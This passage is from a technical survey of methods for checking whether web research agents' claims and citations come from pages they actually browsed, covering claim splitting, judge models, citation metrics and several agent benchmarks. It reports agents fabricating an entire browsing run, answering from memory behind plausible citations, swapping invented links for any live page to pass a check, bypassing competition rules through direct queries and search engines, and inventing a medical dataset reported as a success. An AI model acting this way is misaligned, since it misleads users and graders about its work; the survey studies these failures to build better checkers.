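GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 435 ExpertQA questions and could check and replace their links. The share of links that failed the test fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini. The status of another 10% to 20% of the links remained unknown because of blocks, paywalls and timeouts. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, over as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links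 in its final answers were not live.

Checking that cited links load is an easy way to spare readers broken links. It does not show that the agent opened the page or that the page supports the claim, since a model can pass the check by replacing an invented address with that of any page that loads. The replacement may make an answer from memory harder to detect, because it removes the dead link that would have alerted a reader. The log should therefore keep the original links.

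### Starting from the content instead of the links

Address matching misses claims that have no citation. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the finished work. Its benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the live web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has its own program that checks the result in small steps, 2,716 across all tasks. Of these, 189 are "web visit" checks, which occur in 68% of the tasks and are meant to catch documents that a model filled in from memory.

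For a web-visit check, the program receives the list of addresses the agent visited. It downloads each page and tests whether the information in the document could have come from them, using an exact text match or a judge. The agent can choose its own sources. If the task asks for source links in the document, the program also looks them up in the browsing history. For example, one task asks for a spreadsheet of wedding colours taken from at least three articles. The check uses the agent's record to confirm that it found three, and a judge decides whether they are about weddings.

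This method catches an agent that never visited a relevant page, even if its document cites nothing. It is still weaker than checking against stored observations, because the program downloads the pages again and searches all of them at once. An agent that visited a suitable page but took the fact from memory also passes.

The check also depends on a record of the agent's actions, which some products don't provide. Two of the systems in the study, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, are browsers with a built-in agent, and neither exposes such a record. Gill and colleagues had to do Comet's 189 web-visit checks by hand, but they still counted 114 as failed because the task had no browsing record. Comet passed 52 of the other 75. Leaving out the 114 undecidable checks would raise its share of passed steps across the benchmark from 65% to 68%.

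## How is an answer checked claim by claim against the pages?

A checker has to compare the text of the answer with the text of the pages, because matching URLs cannot show whether a cited page contains the claim it is cited for. Most methods use six stages, though some merge or skip a few.

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | The answer | Short claims | A claim loses a condition, such as a date |
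| Make self-contained | A claim and the text around it | A claim that makes sense alone | The rewrite resolves "it" wrongly or adds a detail |
| Select | All claims | Claims that need a source | Opinions count as failures, or a factual claim goes unchecked |
| Find passages | A claim and a pool of pages | A few passages that may bear on it | The search misses the supporting passage |
| Judge | A claim and its passages | "Supported" or "not supported", sometimes "partial" | The judge accepts a passage that merely shares the topic, or rejects a fair paraphrase |
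| Combine | All verdicts | A score and a list of failures | One trivial mismatch fails a long claim |

### Preparing the claims

A whole sentence is often too large a unit to check. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

However, splitting has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits into one claim per state, but a program could go on to extract "California exists". Trivial claims like this nearly always pass, so they inflate the score.

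Splitting also removes context, which the next stage has to restore. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes the first step as dividing a sentence and the second as adding information. It is hard to tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence describes a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well on its own. But a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and reject the claim, although the original sentence is correct. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore write a second version of each claim with all the available context, look for evidence for both versions, and treat the missing context as important if the verdicts differ.

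Current models rarely distort an answer when they split it into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response it came from, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Next, the checker decides which claims need a source. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every statement as checkable unfairly penalises a model for examples and hypotheticals. *DEER* (2025) sorts the claims in a report by whether their evidence is in the same passage, in an earlier section or nowhere. A conclusion can repeat a cited finding without citing it again, but any new figure in it needs a source.

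The checker also has to decide which sentences a citation covers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) use a program that assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This matches how models often cite, but the program can mark a citation as failing to support sentences it was never meant to cover.

### Finding the passage in a long run

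A research run can return hundreds of pages, too much for one prompt. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, handle this by searching the run's pages separately for each claim:

1. Cut every page into blocks of 15 sentences.
2. Compare each block with the claim using an embedding model, which scores how close two texts are in meaning, and discard blocks that score below 0.4.
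3. Rank the remaining blocks with a second model and keep the best five.
4. Give the claim and these blocks to a small classifier trained to recognise when one text implies another. If it is more than 99% confident that a block supports the claim, accept the claim.
5. Send all other claims to a language model for the verdict.

The classifier settled about 40% of the claims in a trial, so fewer claims went to the expensive judge. The settings in the earlier steps can strongly affect accuracy. When Zhan and colleagues raised the threshold in step 2 from 0.4 to 0.7, the share of correct verdicts on a set of Wikipedia claims fell from 95.2% to 80.3%, presumably because the filter discarded the evidence. Very short blocks also reduced accuracy, probably because they separated sentences that support a claim only when read together.

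Searching by claim works well for a finished report. To audit the whole run, a checker also has to identify which of the agent's many passing remarks matter. DRIFT, the method in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), first reads through the run in order and lists the claims the agent committed to, such as which company a question refers to. It then looks for support for the claims that matter, which avoids counting every abandoned lead as an error.

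A third approach gives the stored run to another agent, which searches it as it would search a file system. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested this with 50 claims from each of three research agents. The auditing agents had to identify the incorrect claims and point to evidence in the record. They were less accurate with the records of the two comparison agents than with those of the third. One of the comparison agents left only a folder of logs, code, data and figures. The runs were mostly data analysis, but an agent auditing web research would also depend on a well-organised log.

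### Judging and combining

The judge must rely only on the pages, not on its own memory. If it accepts a claim just because the claim is true, it will pass answers that the agent wrote from memory, which the check is meant to catch. The training prompt in *ThinknCheck* (2026) therefore limits the model to the facts in the document, and *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge not to rely on memory. *CompareDR* also has separate verdicts for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material. A page that failed to load leads to a verdict of insufficient material, because it has no content that could support or contradict the claim.

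When a checker splits a sentence into parts, it usually counts the sentence as supported only if every part is supported, so wrongly rejecting one part fails the whole sentence. If a judge correctly accepts 95% of supported parts and its errors are independent, it will accept a fully supported four-part sentence only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives partial credit instead. It splits a claim into a core fact and its qualifiers. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" has a core fact (the population) and two qualifiers (the year and the exclusion). If only the year is wrong, the claim scores two thirds rather than zero, and the judge marks the year as the error. Marking the error is useful under either rule, but for traceability the strict rule of scoring the claim zero is still safer, because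 a reader who copies the sentence also copies the wrong year.

### Three measures and a worked answer

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined citation recall and citation precision for their benchmark, ALCE. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of pages cited for claim *s*ᵢ. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the texts in *P* together support *s*, and 0 if they don't. For *m* claims that need a source:

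> citation recall = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ φ(*C*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ)

A claim without a citation scores 0. Precision is a share of citations instead of claims:

> citation precision = useful citations ÷ all citations

A citation *c* can be useful only if φ(*C*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = 1, so every citation on an unsupported claim fails. On a supported claim, *c* fails only if it is irrelevant, which means that both of these hold:

> φ({*c*}, *s*ᵢ) = 0 and φ(*C*ᵢ without *c*, *s*ᵢ) = 1

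In words, the page does not support the claim by itself, and the other cited pages support it without help. The share of traceable claims replaces the cited pages with the run's observations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ:

> traceable share = (1/*m*) × the number of claims *s*ᵢ with φ(*P*, *s*ᵢ) = 1 for some named set *P* of observations

In another invented example, an agent makes five claims about a museum at the Skerrin Point lighthouse. The agent opened the museum's page and a council report. It also cites a catalogue of lenses that it never opened and saw only as a title in the search results.

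| Claim | Cited pages | Where the support is | Do the cited pages support it? | Useful citations | Traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The museum opened in 1987 | Museum | Museum | yes | 1 of 1 | yes |
| 2. It has 12,000 visitors a year | Museum | Council report | no | 0 of 1 | yes |
| 3. The old lens weighs two tonnes | Catalogue | Catalogue | yes | 1 of 1 | no |
| 4. Entry is free on Sundays | Museum, council report | Museum | yes | 1 of 2 | yes |
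| 5. The last keeper left in 1979 | Council report | Neither opened nor cited pages | no | 0 of 1 | no |
| **Total** | | | **3 of 5 (60%)** | **3 of 6 (50%)** | **3 of 5 (60%)** |

Citation recall and the traceable share are both 60%, but only claims 1 and 4 pass both tests. A reader who follows the link for claim 2 will not find the number of visitors, although the agent did receive it. The page linked for claim 3 does give the weight, but the agent never received that page's text, so it cannot have taken the weight from there. The figure probably came from the model's training data or a guess, and the agent then cited a page that happened to match. A checker should therefore report the verdict for each claim as well as the totals.

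Gao and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the precision formula. If one cited page supports all of a claim and another supports half of it, the formula counts the second as irrelevant, although a reader might welcome the confirmation. An answer can also get high citation scores without being useful. A system that returns the top search passage and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

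### Which pages count as evidence

In the museum example, the verdicts depend on which texts the judge may use. A local newspaper that the agent never came across might confirm when the last keeper left.

| Pool of evidence | Question it answers | Claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages | Can a reader confirm the claim from its links? | 1, 3, 4 |
| All opened pages | Did a page the agent opened contain the claim? | 1, 2, 4 |
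| All observations | Did anything the agent received contain it? | 1, 2, 4 |
| Open web | Does any page anywhere support it? | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The second and third pools give different results when the agent takes a fact from a snippet. If the search results had shown the weight of the lens, claim 3 would pass against all observations but fail against the opened pages.

Onweller and colleagues check claims against the cited pages, which they fetch after the run. This works for any product that returns links, even without a log. Searching the open web comes closest to testing whether a claim is true, but it is useless for detecting answers the agent gave from memory, since these pass whenever someone has published the same fact.

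Zhan and colleagues check a cited claim against its cited pages first and, if it fails, against everything the agent retrieved. They call a claim that passes only the second check, such as the number of visitors, a "misattribution", and one that fails both, such as the last keeper's departure, a "fabrication". "Fabrication" is too strong a term here, because it also covers correct answers from memory. A checker that downloads the cited pages itself would pass claim 3 on the first check, so it needs the browsing record to detect that the agent never opened the catalogue.

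*CompareDR* records separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The judge may use extra sources to check the fact, but these cannot make up for a bad citation.

The agent's own notes and drafts do not belong in any of these pools, because they can shape the answer without supporting it. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Zhan and colleagues accept some intermediate remarks that no page supports, if the remarks follow from earlier supported findings or are common knowledge. That rule is reasonable for a remark about what to search next, but applying it to the final report would allow answers from memory.

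### Claims that need special treatment

**Sums and comparisons.** The 63-year interval in the first lighthouse answer is calculated from dates on two pages. *MiniCheck* (2024), which trained a small checking model, counts a claim as supported only if a single document supports it, so this claim would fail. It would also fail under Onweller and colleagues' method, which checks the claim against each citation separately. ALCE joins all the cited passages first and would accept the claim if the agent had cited both pages. *CompareDR* also allows joint evidence, but the judge is not allowed to fill in a missing premise.

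It is safer to treat the two dates as separate claims, check each against its page and have a program subtract them. A claim such as "the tallest lighthouse on the coast" needs both a list of heights and a passage showing that the list is complete.

An answer may round or convert a figure from its source, so an exact text search can miss the supporting page. A search for "12,000", for example, misses a page that gives 11,960 visitors. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that writes research papers, allows a numerical tolerance and converts between percentages and fractions and between seconds and milliseconds. A simple rule for web pages is to round the source's figure to the precision of the claim. If the claim is 12,000, to the nearest thousand, a source figure of 11,960 supports it, but 11,400 does not because it rounds to 11,000.

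Rules for checking claims against their sources need to be tested. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) added a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, just under 0.5% of each group, so it hardly distinguished between them.

**Translated claims.** *MiniCheck* was trained only on English examples, and its developers had no human-labelled data to test it in other languages. In multilingual runs, a checker should compare the answer with the original passage, using a model that can handle both languages. Otherwise an error in the checker's translation can look like an error in the answer. Numbers are a particular risk because the German "Billion" means "trillion" in English.

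No single passage can support a claim that nothing was found, such as "there are no later studies", unless a page states it. The evidence is that no such study appeared in anything the agent looked at, and a judge who sees only five selected passages cannot confirm that. At most, a run can support the narrower claim that the agent searched for certain terms and none of the results it read described a later study. A checker can test this claim against the agent's queries and observations, excluding pages that failed to load.

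A missing mention can also mislead in the other direction. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by Perplexity's search-based system that annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven cases, the evidence against the statement was that Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have. For example, the system listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but Faye's article doesn't mention the film and the film's article doesn't mention her. In another case, the annotators wrongly rejected a statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Arbore's article didn't mention it, but the newspaper's article did.

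**Images and tables.** A judge that reads only text cannot confirm a claim from a screenshot or a chart, so a person or a model that accepts images has to check such claims. Even when a table is available as text, conversion can shift a column, and splitting the page into blocks can separate a number from its heading. *CompareDR* marks formulas and tables from PDF files as unverified and does not let them alone establish exact arithmetic. Repeating the header row and units in every block would prevent some of these errors.

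### From FActScore to MiniCheck

The procedure took its present form in *FActScore*. Min and colleagues had language models write biographies. Annotators then split the texts into facts, starting from a model's first attempt, and checked each fact against English Wikipedia. For a response *y* with the set of facts *A*, the score is:

> *f*(*y*) = (facts in *A* that the source supports) ÷ (all facts in *A*)

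The score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. A research report based on dozens of websites often violates all three, so it can score 90% even when its main conclusion is among the unsupported 10%.

ALCE checked each answer against the 100-word passages that the model had cited, instead of against all of Wikipedia. It treated every sentence as one claim and judged whether the passages supported it using a model trained to recognise when one text implies another.

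SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against search results from the open web. As Metropolitansky and Larson describe it, SAFE extends FActScore's instructions for splitting an answer into claims and makes the claims self-contained in a separate step. A language model then writes a Google query for each claim, reads the results and refines the query. It does this five times and keeps the top three results each time, so a verdict can draw on up to 15 results.

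Checking an answer claim by claim requires many calls to a model. *MiniCheck* estimates that a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words needs 130 to 205 separate checks. The paper therefore introduces a 770-million-parameter model that roughly matched GPT-4 on the paper's own benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, at less than 1/400 of the cost.

They achieved this mainly through difficult training examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only when combined, and then a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving out one of them produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. The developers also removed sentences one at a time from documents written by people. These examples taught the small model to check every part of a claim and to combine information from several sentences.

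Later work has adapted this approach. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a larger MiniCheck model on artificial financial claims, which raised its accuracy on a separate financial test from 69.2% to 75.6%. *ThinknCheck* trains a compact model to write a short line of reasoning before it answers yes or no, so a person can see why it rejected a claim.

### Newer ways of splitting

Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, deals with ambiguous sentences before splitting them into claims. A language model first removes unverifiable content. It then looks for words with unclear references and for sentences with two possible structures. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. The model rewrites the sentence if the context shows which meaning is intended; otherwise, Claimify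 drops the whole sentence. In the final claims, square brackets mark words that the model inferred from the context.

The researchers compared Claimify with earlier methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, running every method with GPT-4o. They broke each sentence into pieces of information and labelled each piece as checkable or not.

| Method | Checkable pieces covered | Uncheckable pieces kept out | Claims that follow from the text |
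|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 89.1% |

VeriScore rarely includes an opinion but misses almost half of what it should check, while SAFE and DnD include nearly everything. Claimify has the best balance, but it discards ambiguous sentences along with any clear facts in them. A traceability check that uses Claimify should list those sentences as unchecked and count them in the total.

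Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a splitter to suit the checker that follows it. They first trained a model with eight billion parameters to imitate a much larger one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for using the right format, producing claims that led the checker to the correct verdict, and meeting a list of quality criteria. The model produced an average of 8.1 claims per text, compared with 22.9 for FActScore's instructions and 1.7 for an earlier trained splitter. Verdicts were about two points better than those obtained with VeriScore's instructions. A splitter trained this way may work less well with a different checker.

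It is less clear how much splitting helps, if at all. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, splitting single sentences into facts raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered the best small model's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Liu and colleagues found that their splitting method beat others overall on short claims with given evidence, but that judging each claim whole worked better still, by only 0.3 points with one model and by 4.1 with another.

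Longer texts give a different result. Hobbs and Hinson's system split up news summaries of several sentences, in which a single wrong detail is easy to miss. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 when reading each summary whole. However, the system also wrongly rejected about 12 more of the 501 supported summaries than that model did. An error analysis, done by AI agents and not checked by a person, found eight cases where the system succeeded and the component model failed because the system read one sentence at a time. Splitting a research report into single sentences or simple claims is therefore worthwhile if the aim is to catch unsupported claims, though it causes some false alarms. Splitting further mainly helps to locate an error.

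### The strongest checkers of 2026

By November 2026, the top five single models on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard were "decision models", which companies had begun to release that year. A decision model takes a question, such as whether a document supports a claim, and a fixed set of answers. It returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The five are Bespoke Labs' Nimble, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe's Jev and Liquid AI's d1-ultra.

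GauntletScore, a commercial system whose founders wrote the report on it, combines several models:

1. It breaks a claim into parts and turns each part into a closed question.
2. Two decision models answer every question, and the system stores each answer with its source.
3. A slower general-purpose model also reads the claim, unless the first two both find it supported with high confidence.
4. A fixed formula starts from even odds and adjusts them with each answer. It limits how far one answer can move the result and counts evidence from the same origin once.
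5. A contradiction counts only if two models agree on it.

The system scored 79.51 on the benchmark, where guessing gives 50, which is statistically tied with the 79.45 scored by the best version of Nimble. The system's practical advantage is its stored record, which lets a reviewer see which part of a claim failed and what each model answered. On a sample of the claims, the general-purpose model alone did about as well as the system, but it caught more unsupported claims and wrongly rejected more supported ones.

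Requiring two models to agree makes the system less likely to reject a claim. This suits an editor who doesn't want to waste time on false alarms. Someone looking for untraceable claims may prefer the stricter single model, even though it means checking more flagged claims.

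## How do tests of web agents catch answers that were not found by browsing?

Many tests of web agents use questions with one short answer, such as a name or a number, and compare the agent's final answer with a reference. An agent therefore gets full marks for a correct answer from memory, such as the name of a lighthouse's designer.

In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a sample of 300 BrowseComp questions without any tools, and it got 17% of them right. A grader has to examine the agent's run as well as its answer to tell whether the agent found the answer by browsing.

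### Separate scores for the answer and the evidence

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho et al., 2026) tests agents on 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. In one run, the agent had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition linked to stress and emotional exhaustion. But the site's search had returned only loosely related pages, such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement never appeared on screen.

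For each task, annotators listed in advance what an agent has to see to justify an answer. If the user wants a protection plan for a product, the list can include the plan's name, price, accident coverage and warranty terms. The agent can choose any suitable plan and any route to it. A judge extracts the text and visual details from the run's screenshots and compares them with the list and the answer. This gives three values for each task *t*, each either 0 or 1:

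- *s*(*t*) is 1 if the answer appears to complete the task.
- *e*(*t*) is 1 if the screenshots contain all the required evidence.
- *g*(*t*) is 1 if this evidence supports the answer's main claims.

The test then reports three averages over all tasks:

> task success = average of *s*(*t*)
>
> evidence success = average of *s*(*t*) × *e*(*t*)
>
> grounded success = average of *s*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) × *g*(*t*)

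Google's Gemini agent had the highest task success, at 83.2%, but its grounded success was only 48.6%. In 12.7% of all tasks, the answer looked successful although the agent had not seen all the required evidence. In another 21.8%, it had seen the evidence but made claims beyond it. Three people reviewed the 27 Gemini runs that the judge placed in the first group, and all three found evidence missing in 25 of them.

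The 12.7% also includes cases such as an agent confirming a plan's price but not its warranty terms, so it does not directly measure answers from memory.

### Searching the whole run for support

Nam and colleagues need a list of required evidence for every task. Yen and colleagues avoid this by checking whatever claims the agent makes. They tested o3 in four frameworks, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it reads. A judge, also o3, looked for unsupported claims as follows:

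1. Split the agent's explanation of its answer into at most ten claims.
2. Go through the tool responses and note which claims each one supports.
3. Count a claim as unsupported if no response supports it.

The judge checks for two other failures separately. To find ignored answers, it looks for the reference answer in the tool responses. To find out whether the agent gave up, it reads only the final output. The table shows the results on BrowseComp. Yen and colleagues chose the settings closest in cost to SLIM's, but the average cost per question still ranged from 18 cents for ReAct to $1.43 for Search-o1.

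| Framework | Correct | Gave up | Answer ignored | Unsupported claims in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 56.7% |
| Search-o1 | 48.3% | 4.3% | 26.0% | 46.8% |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 20.0% | 32.3% | 1.7% | 96.2% |
| SLIM | 56.0% | 27.7% | 30.7% | 19.0% |

The frameworks' designs explain some of these differences. ReAct adds the text of up to ten pages to the model's input after every search. Once the text no longer fits, the model has to answer without tools, so many of its answers come from memory. Hugging Face's agent used no tools in 10% of its runs. SLIM, which Yen and colleagues developed, shows the model short search results, then lets it choose which pages to open.

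The last column covers only wrong answers from agents that did not give up. For SLIM, that leaves about 49 of the 300 runs, so its rate is imprecise. More importantly, the judge never examined the explanations behind correct answers, where lucky guesses would be. The same procedure could check those explanations.

The "answer ignored" column is ambiguous. Yen and colleagues define an ignored answer as one the agent came across but did not use, but they describe counting every run in which a tool response contained the correct answer. If the column includes only wrong runs, SLIM had received the right answer in about 70% of the runs it failed (30.7 of 44 percentage points). If it includes all runs, at least 25% of SLIM's runs ended in a correct answer that the judge found in no tool response. The first reading is more likely, since o3 answered only 17% of the questions correctly without tools.

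To avoid reading every response for every claim, *DynaRev* (2026) checks the last recorded page first. If that page is not enough, a program looks for earlier pages that mention the subject of the claim, and a judge reads only those. A matching word does not count as evidence, and the claim stays unverified if none of the pages supports it.

A grader can also withhold the reference answer from the judge, which might otherwise read support for it into a vague passage. *SearchAtlas* (2026) has the judge use only the run to predict whether an answer is correct, and instructs it not to draw on its own knowledge or solve the question itself.

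### Checking that the agent reached the right page

Some tests score how an agent reached its answer. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,550 tasks for 800 live websites, divided into three protocols. Every task starts at a given web address, and agents may not use search engines. People scored the runs of six agents, all based on models from 2025 or earlier.

| Protocol | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Average success | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
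|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reach the target page | 1,000 | 21.1% | 37.1% |
| II | Reach the target page with written instructions for the site | 1,000 | 29.2% | 45.2% |
| III | Reach the page and return the exact answer | 100 | 11.8% | 21.0% |

Protocols I and II share 550 tasks. In Protocol III, agents must find details inside documents, databases and charts, such as the prerequisites of a computer science course in MIT's 2021–2022 catalogue. Gemini reached the right page in 43% of these tasks and Claude 4.5 in 34%, but the rates fell to 21% and 16% when graders also required the right answer.

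An agent can visit the right page and still give an answer that isn't on it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that opened the summary of a paper on image captioning. The improvement given in the summary was 2.8%, but the agent reported 6.2%.

Dong and colleagues built an automatic judge, NavEval, for the first two protocols. It uses the network requests that the browser sends while the agent works, because these contain search terms and filter settings that a screenshot may not show. NavEval works in four steps:

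1. Record the requests, the addresses visited, the agent's actions and the last screenshot.
2. Keep only requests to the task's own website, and remove random or irrelevant fields.
3. Have a language model split the task into separate requirements and look for evidence of each.
4. Pass the run only if the evidence confirms every requirement.

Suppose the task is to find flats with exactly two bedrooms. If the request filters for "2+" bedrooms, the run fails, even if every flat in the last screenshot has two. Checking the request could also catch errors like the one in *SGR-BENCH*, where an agent searched a complaints database for the wrong phrase and then analysed the results correctly.

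The method's formal inputs include the agent's actions, but the published prompt gives the model only the task, the addresses, the filtered requests and the last screenshot. The model therefore has to infer the agent's actions from the requests.

NavEval's prompt also leaves out the agent's answer, so NavEval cannot check whether the answer came from the page. *HANSEL* (2026) distinguishes process evidence, such as a search term or a selected filter, from content evidence, such as the value itself. NavEval has detailed process evidence, but its only content evidence is one screenshot. This suits a test of navigation, but Protocol III requires more, and Dong and colleagues had people score that protocol.

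### A competition that banned answers from memory

The WebRetriever Challenge 2026 turned Protocol III into a competition with 100 hidden tasks. *WebFovea*, the report on the agent that came second with 57 points out of 100, describes the competition's rules. Every action has to follow from the current page, so agents may not jump to precomputed results or query a site's data directly. They have to find the answer on the authoritative page of the designated site during the current session, without using stored answers or search engines. The organisers compare each answer with a reference and review the runs and code by hand.

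These rules require more than traceability. The competition rejects a correct figure that an agent copied from a search engine's snippet, even though the answer is traceable.

An early version of the agent often broke the rules. It had an action for opening any address, which it used 692 times in 70 practice tasks. It queried data services directly in 18 tasks and visited search engines in 21. These shortcuts produced 58% of its correct answers, and comparing those answers with the references would not have revealed the shortcuts.

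In two other failures, the answer did not come from any page. In one task, the agent could not get past a captcha and answered from memory. In another, the model wrote a whole run in a single reply, inventing its later actions, the browser's responses and a final answer. The surrounding program accepted the reply, and the agent submitted the answer at step 1 without having seen the data. A grader who read only the model's text would have found a plausible search, but the browser's log would have shown that it never happened. Graders should therefore take observations from the tools' own records, never from the model's account.

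The developer added several guards:

- The program keeps only the first action in each reply and discards the rest, which prevents a run written in advance from taking effect.
- The agent can no longer enter an address, run code on a page or send its own requests.
- The prompt tells the model to answer only from what it saw in the current session, or else to submit an empty answer.
- The prompt also tells it to submit only when the answer is visible in the current screenshot, with all filters still applied.

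The first two guards are part of the program, so the model cannot bypass them. The last two are only instructions, and no program compares the submitted answer with the screenshot. An agent stuck at a captcha could still answer from memory. The developer proposes adding a separate model call that is given only the task, the last screenshot and the answer. This check would also catch misread numbers, but it would not work for answers that combine several pages.

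In the last practice test of 24 tasks, the agent reached every final page through the site's own interface, and the organisers deducted no points from its final score after their review. This is good evidence that the agent stopped using shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the agent didn't answer from memory, because a remembered answer can match what is on the final page.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a related failure in a medical task. The agent could not download a patient record, so it invented a complete dataset, analysed it and presented its clinical recommendation as a success. If an agent saves invented data in a file and opens it later, the data appears as tool output. A grader has to exclude this output, as well as the agent's own notes.

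Reference answers can also cause grading errors. In 13 of the challenge's 100 public practice tasks, the reference no longer matched the live site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. When a reference is outdated, an agent fails if it reads the current page but passes if it remembers the old value. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with every reference answer, which would let a grader recognise such cases.

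### Checking cited pages when the run is missing

Because many commercial agents do not reveal their runs, *Mind2Web 2* (2025) checks answers against the pages they cite. It has 130 long search tasks, many with answers that change over time. Each task has its own judge, a program that combines a language model with a tree of criteria. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603.

At the bottom of the tree are simple yes-or-no checks. Some concern the answer itself, such as whether a price is within budget. For others, the judge opens a cited page and decides whether it supports a statement. A criterion can be critical or non-critical. The score of a node *v* is:

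> *s*(*v*) = 0 if any critical criterion below it scores less than 1
>
> *s*(*v*) = the average of its non-critical criteria if all critical ones pass
>
> *s*(*v*) = 1 if all its criteria are critical and pass

For example, one task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. If three pieces meet all their requirements, the answer scores 0.6 if the total is within budget and 0 if it is over. A wardrobe counts only if it passes all its criteria, including the checks against its product page, so a suitable wardrobe earns no credit if the page does not confirm its details.

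An analysis of the answers found three kinds of source problem: invalid links, missing links, and links to pages that don't support the statement. One agent invented a link to an Amazon product without visiting Amazon. OpenAI's Operator, which works in a browser, often reached the right page but then gave a slightly different address, which in one task was wrong by a few words. A log would show that the agent had found this answer, but *Mind2Web 2* fails it because a reader cannot follow the link.

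The opposite error is more serious for detecting answers from memory. The judge has no access to the run, so it would pass a claim like the lens's weight in the museum example, where the agent cited a page that supported the claim but that it had never read.

### Answers that fit only part of the question

An agent can base its answer on real pages and still not answer the question. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 human-written questions about Korean topics and another 100 generated by a browsing agent. In each set, just under half of the questions combine several separate conditions that together identify one answer, and the rest require a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. GPT-5.5 did best on the human-written questions, with 45.7% correct.

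In one case, the model had to identify a television drama before looking for a song on its soundtrack. It started with the clues about the song, settled on the drama *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo* and answered "Trapped Heart", which is on that drama's soundtrack, but the drama was the wrong one. Lee and colleagues use the term "candidate capture" for cases where a model chooses a candidate, then searches for confirmation and treats unchecked conditions as met.

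Another question asked for a K-pop group that met conditions on its members' nationality, a competition before its debut and its album releases. The model searched for each condition separately and applied the conditions to different artists. It answered "Winner", which does not meet the condition on albums. The correct answer was "Ladies' Code".

A claim-by-claim check could pass the statement that "Trapped Heart" belongs to the soundtrack of *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*. To find the mistake, the checker has to add the claims that the answer leaves unstated. For a question with conditions *c*₁ to *c*ₖ and an answer *a*:

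> the agent found *a* only if, for every condition *c*ⱼ, some named set of observations supports the claim that *a* meets *c*ⱼ

*K-BROWSECOMP* compares only final answers with reference answers, which is enough to reject wrong answers such as "Trapped Heart" and "Winner". But a model that commits to a candidate early and happens to be right gets full marks without having checked the other conditions.

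The amount of browsing does not reveal such answers. GPT-5.5, which was limited to ten searches, averaged 9.2 when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. In Nam and colleagues' Korean tasks, Gemini averaged 15.9 steps for grounded successes and 18.9 for all task successes. Finishing a task is not a reliable sign either. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, the best newly trained agent finished 96% of its tasks, but its F1 score for the individual items it returned was 0.45.

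### Should a correct answer fail if the agent did not find it?

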